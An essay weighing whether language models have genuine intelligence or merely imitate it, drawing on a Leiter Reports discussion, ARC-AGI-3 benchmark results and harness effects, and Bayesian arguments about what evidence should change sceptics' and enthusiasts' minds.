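In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, some philosophers thought the answer was obviously yes and others thought it was obviously no. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog and writes about law, cited studies finding that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges sometimes decide for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions can't learn them. Another contributor replied that this would make a model ignorant, not unintelligent. That seems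 right, since a clever person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

### Four possible marks of imitation

If programs only imitate intelligence, they should fail in ways that intelligent people don't. Critics have suggested several such failures, and researchers can test for them.

An imitator might fail when someone changes a familiar problem slightly. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them. If the boat can carry all three, a program that only recalls the famous answer will still describe seven crossings. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. A fair test would give people and machines the original and changed versions of many problems and compare how far each group's scores fall.

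Researchers can also use problems that weren't available during training. OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could exploit software flaws from the previous three months, and reported substantially better results there as well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in that year's contest scored 91.25 per cent on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. These results are hard to explain by recall, but they don't rule out that small changes to familiar problems can mislead a model. The robot model that Xie and Alanwar trained failed that kind of test because it followed the familiar layout of the scene even when the instruction had changed.

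Some contributors to Leiter Reports thought that models can only interpolate, or fill the gaps between examples they have seen. Another answered that a model's inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input lies outside the range of those examples. Interpolation is therefore hard to distinguish from extrapolation in a large model, and tests on new problems are more informative.

Another possible sign of imitation is uneven performance on tasks that the same person would find similarly easy. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored poorly on simple puzzle games. This was partly because the official test harness didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning. When OpenAI changed the settings to keep that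 reasoning and condense the model's history when it got too long, the score tripled. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level, the model completed all six levels.

A person who forgot their plan after every move would play badly too. But the harness doesn't explain all the unevenness. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, at 96.5 per cent on its first set of visual puzzles, 81.7 per cent on the second and 2.55 per cent on the games. A high score on one kind of puzzle doesn't guarantee the general ability people infer from it. People's abilities are uneven too, and a brilliant mathematician may be a poor cook, but someone who can solve all those puzzles can usually learn a simple game.

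Those games, which make up ARC-AGI-3, also test learning from few examples. They come with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with skilled people, and slow trial and error lowers it sharply. Particle News reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people solved the games reliably, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

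| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with ARC Prize's harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's adapter | 100% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out the gap between the two September scores. The gap makes it harder to credit the model alone, but a harness that lets a model keep its notes doesn't give it the rules of a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally need about as many actions as people do.

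Some systems learn a game by writing a program. One of them, Tycho, can model the game's rules in code, test the model against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 100 per cent on the public games. Anyone can study those games in advance, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on private ones. But a program that predicts what will happen in an unfamiliar game, and drops a rule when what happens contradicts it, does much of what people do when they learn.

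The best models can therefore learn some new things about as efficiently as people. They still aren't efficient learners by Chollet's definition, because they were first trained on trillions of words, far more than a child encounters before playing a first game. Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games, in which case part of the rise would come from practice.

There is less evidence on continual learning. The test is to teach a system something new, delete the conversation and any notes, and check a week later whether it still knows it. Most models in use would fail, because their parameters stay the same between conversations. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote in mid-2026 that models didn't yet have true continual learning, but suspected that the obstacle was cost more than any technical limit. People normally pass this test easily. Henry Molaison couldn't,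 because brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form most new memories, but he could still reason and scored above average on intelligence tests. Failing to retain new knowledge therefore seriously limits what someone can become, but it doesn't show that their present reasoning is fake.

Several older failures have largely disappeared. Early models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", partly because they process words in chunks of several letters. In 2023 the philosopher Luciano Floridi cited failures at simple mathematics and at Turing's test as evidence that models lack intelligence. By March 2025, according to Johnson, people in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after a contributor to Leiter Reports had written that year that there was no evidence that models could produce original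 proofs and no reason to expect any.

### What would change each side's mind?

Gilestro calls it a "mimicry trap" when someone admits that a performance is good but treats it as imitation whatever the evidence. One of his examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Printers refused to believe she had written her poems, but in 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning, not the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything done to machines.

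Gilestro therefore asks sceptics what a machine would have to do before they stopped calling it a mimic. Their answer should describe a test that someone could run, and they should choose it before seeing the result. Passing it should also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why this matters:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the system is intelligent ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

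If a sceptic thinks a perfect imitation would produce the same evidence as intelligence, the fraction is always 1 and no evidence can change the odds. Feser might accept this, because he says his view is a conceptual point, not a hypothesis. When one of his readers asked whether there was anything computers would never be able to do, another answered that Feser's argument doesn't depend on how good the simulation gets. If that is right, the argument gives no reason to expect a program to fail.

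Other sceptics make claims that evidence could refute. One contributor to Leiter Reports said that models could draw a possum but mislabelled its body parts because they have no experience of animals. Another contributor blamed the way engineers had attached vision to the models and expected a fix within one to three years. If models without bodies learn to label animals correctly, the first explanation will be much less plausible.

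Bayes' rule applies to enthusiasts too. If passing a test makes it more likely that a system is intelligent, failing it must make that less likely. Chen and colleagues count olympiad medals in favour of intelligence, but answer many of the failures by saying that people fail in similar ways. Each answer may be reasonable, but together they leave it unclear what failure would count against intelligence. A month after their article appeared, the leading models scored below 1 per cent on games that people could solve. That was evidence against the claim that models already had flexible, general competence, even if a poor harness explained some of the low scores. Sceptics who relied on those scores in March should count the November scores against their own view.

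An enthusiast could say in advance which failures would count against their view. Models' abilities would seem to depend heavily on preparation if small changes to familiar problems lowered their scores far more than people's, or if every new type of game again brought their scores close to zero until developers had trained them on similar ones. One contributor to Leiter Reports named no such failure, asked who cares whether models understand meaning, and declared the "case closed", a position no more open to evidence than that of a sceptic who refuses to consider any.

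### Where the dispute is about the word "genuine"

Much of the dispute is about facts. Researchers can find out whether a model memorised an answer, how well it handles new problems, how quickly it learns and what it retains. They can also study its internal states, which helps to address Block's question about how it produces its answers.

Maudlin thinks that a machine's origin is relevant too. Shoppers usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more carefully if they know that someone has been making convincing fakes. Gilestro also accepts that origin is evidence, but asks readers to imagine finding the same model on an alien probe. He suspects that many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. Both could be right, since knowing that engineers trained a model to imitate text is a good reason for suspicion at first, but a weaker one once the model has passed many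 tests that an imitation should fail.

People who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about whether a program is intelligent. Maudlin calls something intelligent only if it produces its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to the way people do. Block imagines Martians who think very differently from people, and he counts them as intelligent because they don't just repeat what others have thought. An original proof is good evidence of intelligence by Block's standard, but by Maudlin's it also matters how closely the process that produced it resembles human thought. Experiments can't settle which standard to use, because the two standards are different decisions about what "genuine intelligence" means.

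Rapaport (2026) says in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the nature of intelligence matters less than whether people consider a machine intelligent. He borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary user accepts what a model says, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for its weaknesses. Most users only have friendly conversations. If they hear that a model is genuinely intelligent, they may trust it with tasks nobody has tested it on.
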